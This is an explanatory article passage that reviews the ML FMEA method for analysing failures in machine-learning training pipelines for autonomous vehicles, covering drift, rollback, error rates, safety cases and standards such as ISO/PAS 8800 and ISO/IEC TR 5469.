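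All three preprocessing rows have the same failure mode, but each has its own guide word, cause and control. Schmitt and colleagues are considering different guide words because the failures they found fall into three groups: problems with the data, limits of the model, and limits of deployment. These groups would help a team sort its rows, but a guide word like "missing" is probably a better prompt for finding new rows than "data problem". Schmitt and colleagues also keep the RPN, although the AIAG and VDA handbook they cite had replaced it with action priority.

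### Controls that do not match their causes

Some of the template's pre-filled controls would not prevent the causes they are listed against. For incorrectly scaled data, the template recommends automated feature engineering, software that creates and evaluates new inputs, but this software can run normally on wrongly scaled numbers. For poorly chosen inputs, the template recommends documenting every transformation, which makes a mistake easier to trace but does not improve the inputs.

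The paper listed optimising the chosen model's settings as the control against choosing the wrong type of model. In their conference slides, Schmitt and colleagues suggested better measures: understanding the problem, documenting the characteristics of the data, and comparing several types of model on the same data. The template can improve with use, but until it does, a team that treats it as a checklist could complete every item and leave some causes in place.

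Cross-validation has a narrower use than its place in the template suggests, because it can detect overfitting but not a gap that runs through the whole dataset. In k-fold cross-validation, developers divide the data into k parts and train the model k times, leaving out a different part each time for testing. If the results vary widely, the model probably depends too much on particular examples. But if the cleaning software has removed most of the snowy images, all k parts will have few of them, and the results may still agree closely.

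### Validation after deployment

Validation comes after deployment in the list because deployment means moving the model from the cloud to the vehicle's processor, as Schmitt and his co-authors explained at a 2025 online event recorded in Torc's *The ML FMEA Virtual Event*. The processor has limited memory and computing power, so developers may have to reshape the model. They then validate the reshaped version before releasing it for use on the road.

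The template distinguishes a test set that is unrepresentative from one that depends on the training data. EUROCONTROL's random test set probably depended on its training data, and the dependence could be stronger for the grip estimator. At fifty estimates a second, ten seconds on one icy stretch produce 500 nearly identical samples, and a random split would put some of them in the training set and the rest in the test set.

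Schmitt and colleagues recommend collecting an independent dataset for validation. This removes the dependence, but the set will still contain no icy roads if all the new drives take place around Seville. Their control for unrepresentative sets is testing with real-world data, which also works only if the tests cover the places and seasons in which the cars will drive.

### Rollback and drift

Schmitt and colleagues recommend a rollback function in case a new version turns out worse than the old one. The manufacturer could then quickly restore an earlier release whose limitations are already known and may already have suitable safeguards. They also advise against letting the model keep learning in the vehicle, since it would then change without anyone validating it.

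Rollback limits the harm only if somebody notices the problem. Suppose a new version makes one additional dangerous error per 10,000 hours of driving, and 1,000 trucks each drive ten hours a day. The fleet then has one additional error a day. If the manufacturer needs 30 days to recognise the pattern and an hour to roll back, about 30 additional errors occur in that time. A faster rollback would hardly change that number, so the team should score the rollback row together with the monitoring row.

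Monitoring after release has to deal with two kinds of drift. In data drift, the inputs change, for instance because the manufacturer starts selling the car in a snowier country. In concept drift, the same input calls for a different answer. For example, if the manufacturer switches to a harder tyre, the camera images may look the same even though the car has less grip.

A tool that compares current inputs with the training data can detect the snow but not the tyre. Detecting concept drift requires knowing the correct outputs, which for the grip estimator are available only when the car brakes hard enough to reveal the true grip. One driver may brake that hard only a few times a year, so the manufacturer would have to pool data from across its fleet.

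Schmitt and colleagues also recommend safety performance indicators, which are measurements with a permitted range. For example, the manufacturer could count how often the wheels begin to lock after the network predicted good grip. If this normally happens once in 10,000 braking manoeuvres, a rate of two in 10,000 could trigger an investigation before an accident happens.

### From process scores to error rates

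In a factory, the occurrence and detection scores describe a stream of parts. If a worn tool spoils one part in 1,000 and the inspectors catch 90 percent of the bad ones, one customer in 10,000 receives a faulty part. A training pipeline produces a single model, which the manufacturer copies into every vehicle. If the data-cleaning procedure has a 10 percent chance of introducing a serious bias, and there is a 20 percent chance that nobody notices it, there is a 2 percent chance that every vehicle has the defect and a 98 percent chance that none does. An occurrence score for the pipeline is therefore a judgment about one project, and the manufacturer can't check it by counting defective parts.

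Even if the defect is certain, its effect on the error rate is unknown. Losing 40 percent of the icy recordings might raise the grip estimator's error rate on ice from 20 percent to 22 percent, or to 60 percent. The scores in the row would be the same in both cases, but with ice on 5 percent of roads, the overall error rate would be 1.1 percent in the first case and 3 percent in the second.

At the event, Schmitt and his co-authors explained that the ML FMEA fits into a larger system FMEA, which passes severity scores down to it and receives occurrence scores from it. But the method has no formula for turning a pipeline score into one that a system FMEA can use. The authors described the RPN as an estimate for comparing defects, and said that the required level of rigour has to come from the whole-system analysis.

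One of them suggested how that might work, using invented numbers. The team would start from a target such as 10 FIT (ten failures in a billion hours) and calculate how reliably 1,000 training images must be correct. The connection between these two quantities is missing. If a team checks 1,000 randomly chosen images and finds no errors, up to about 0.3 percent of the whole set could still be wrong, and this percentage does not determine how often a truck will fail in an hour.

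Developers can measure the connection for a single cause by experiment. They could train the grip estimator once with the full set of icy recordings and once without the 40 percent, then test both versions on the same icy roads. The difference would show how much this bias degrades the estimator's performance. Testing every row this way would require many training runs, but a team could do it for the few rows with the highest severity.

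### Applications since 2025

At least one earlier study applied FMEA to an ML pipeline. *Beyond the ML Model* (2023) used both FMEA and STPA to analyze the development of text-to-image systems, drawing on interviews with experts and workshops with artists. It divided the work into three scopes along the pipeline and used scoring scales from the car industry. Deciding where each scope began and ended was difficult.

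The ML FMEA paper does not apply the method, and Schmitt and colleagues wrote that a proof of concept was still to come. By the time of the event, which more than 500 people joined, Torc had spent several months applying the method to one of its models. Schmitt and colleagues also invited other organisations to form a group to compare experiences and publish findings, but only in general terms so that nobody would have to reveal company secrets.

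A second paper, *The ML FMEA in Action* (Schmitt, Shinde and colleagues, 2026), written for the SAE World Congress in April 2026, added two steps to the pipeline. "Step Zero" defines the problem and analyzes the hazards of the whole system, which gives the severity scores a proper source. The other step covers building the ground truth, meaning the answers that the model learns to reproduce, or the reward signals for models that learn by trial and error.

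The ground-truth step fills a surprising gap. None of the paper's eleven steps covered labelling, which appeared only as an example under preprocessing. Yet at the 2025 event, the authors' main example of what the method could uncover was a series of annotation errors. They explained that a safety analysis might recommend better training data when the recordings were fine and the annotators had made the same mistake throughout. If annotators mark every wet road as dry, checks on file structure and missing values will not detect the error.

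*The ML FMEA in Action* also introduces severity, occurrence and detection criteria written for machine learning, because the traditional ones were ambiguous. It illustrates the two new steps with applications to autonomous vehicles and a humanoid robot. Its abstract calls the method "proven" but does not report how many defects the method found or include a comparison with a team that worked without it.

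Such a comparison would not be very difficult, because a company could plant errors in a training pipeline much as Nealon and colleagues planted them in cases given to radiotherapy reviewers. It could mislabel one batch of images, delete most of the night-time recordings and copy part of the training set into the test set. If teams with the template found more of these errors than teams without it, that would be direct evidence that the ML FMEA helps teams find errors.

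### Process evidence in a safety case

The lack of a link to error rates matters less if nobody uses the ML FMEA to prove that a model is accurate. Schmitt and his co-authors call it one component of a safety case and say it does not replace hazard analysis. At the event, they explained that a claim that a model is safe enough needs support both from tests in simulation, on closed courses and on public roads, and from the way the developers made the model.

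This argument is sound, because conclusions drawn from test results depend on conditions that the results cannot confirm. If the grip estimator makes no dangerous error on 1,000 icy stretches, its rate of dangerous errors on ice is below about 0.3 percent with 95 percent confidence. That conclusion holds only if the stretches resemble those on which customers will drive and the developers did not train on them. Records of how the team collected and divided its data can show whether both conditions are met.

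However, process evidence cannot replace the test. The authors said at the event that a quality process will produce a quality model, but black ice is almost invisible to a camera, so a team can follow every control and still end up with a network that overestimates the grip on it, an error that only tests on ice would reveal.

They also claim that a completed template can serve as evidence of "the highest level of rigor" in development. It shows that the team considered a list of causes, but an assessor would learn more from what the controls produced, such as the count of icy roads before and after cleaning or a list of the drives in each dataset. Learning assurance in aviation similarly calls for evidence about the data and the trained model, and a description of the process.

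### ISO/IEC TR 5469, ISO/PAS 8800 and the planned successor

Schmitt and colleagues developed the method because they found the existing standards too general. SOTIF mentions an analysis of the offline training process, and UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, requires acceptable training data and evidence of engineering rigour. In their view, neither gives developers a specific technique for the whole pipeline.

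Two newer documents deal with AI directly. ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence* (2024), covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment, and AI as a tool for developing safety functions. It is a technical report, so it describes properties, risk factors, methods and processes but sets no requirements. Schmitt and colleagues write that it lists FMEA "at the process level" among its methods, with little guidance on how to do one. Elsewhere they write that it recommends a process FMEA for offline training, which sounds stronger. Either way, a company that uses the ML FMEA can say it follows the report's advice, but not that it has met a requirement.

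ISO's *Road vehicles* (PAS 8800, 2024) applies to safety-related systems that use AI in series-production road vehicles, except mopeds. It addresses the risk that a vehicle behaves dangerously because of insufficient outputs or other errors. ISO says the document provides a set of safety-related properties that a manufacturer can use to make a convincing claim that no unreasonable risk remains. It focuses on machine learning but does not cover particular methods, such as deep neural networks, in detail.

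PAS 8800 includes requirements for conformity. Schmitt and colleagues say that it calls for analyses to ensure that developers apply rigour and best practice throughout the pipeline, and that the ML FMEA can help with this. Their paper listed the document as under development, although ISO had published it four months earlier. *The ML FMEA in Action* maps the method's results to the requirements of PAS 8800, SOTIF, UL 4600, TR 5469 and ISO/TS 5083. Such a mapping helps a manufacturer organise its evidence, but the quality of the evidence depends on what the team did at each step.

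In February 2026, ISO moved PAS 8800 to stage 90.92, its code for a document that needs revision. ISO and IEC are preparing a three-part technical specification, TS 22440, to follow TR 5469. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German entry for the first part, describes requirements for properties, risk factors, processes, methods and architectures, for use alongside existing functional safety standards. The second part will contain guidance, and the third will contain examples of application.

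The change from a report to a specification matters for the ML FMEA because manufacturers could then have to meet requirements on processes and methods that TR 5469 only describes. But voting on a committee draft of the third part closed only in April 2026, according to ISO/IEC, and the British catalogue still listed ISO/IEC TR 5469 as current in August. A manufacturer planning its analyses in late 2026 therefore probably still has to use the 2024 documents and expect to revise its template when the new ones appear.
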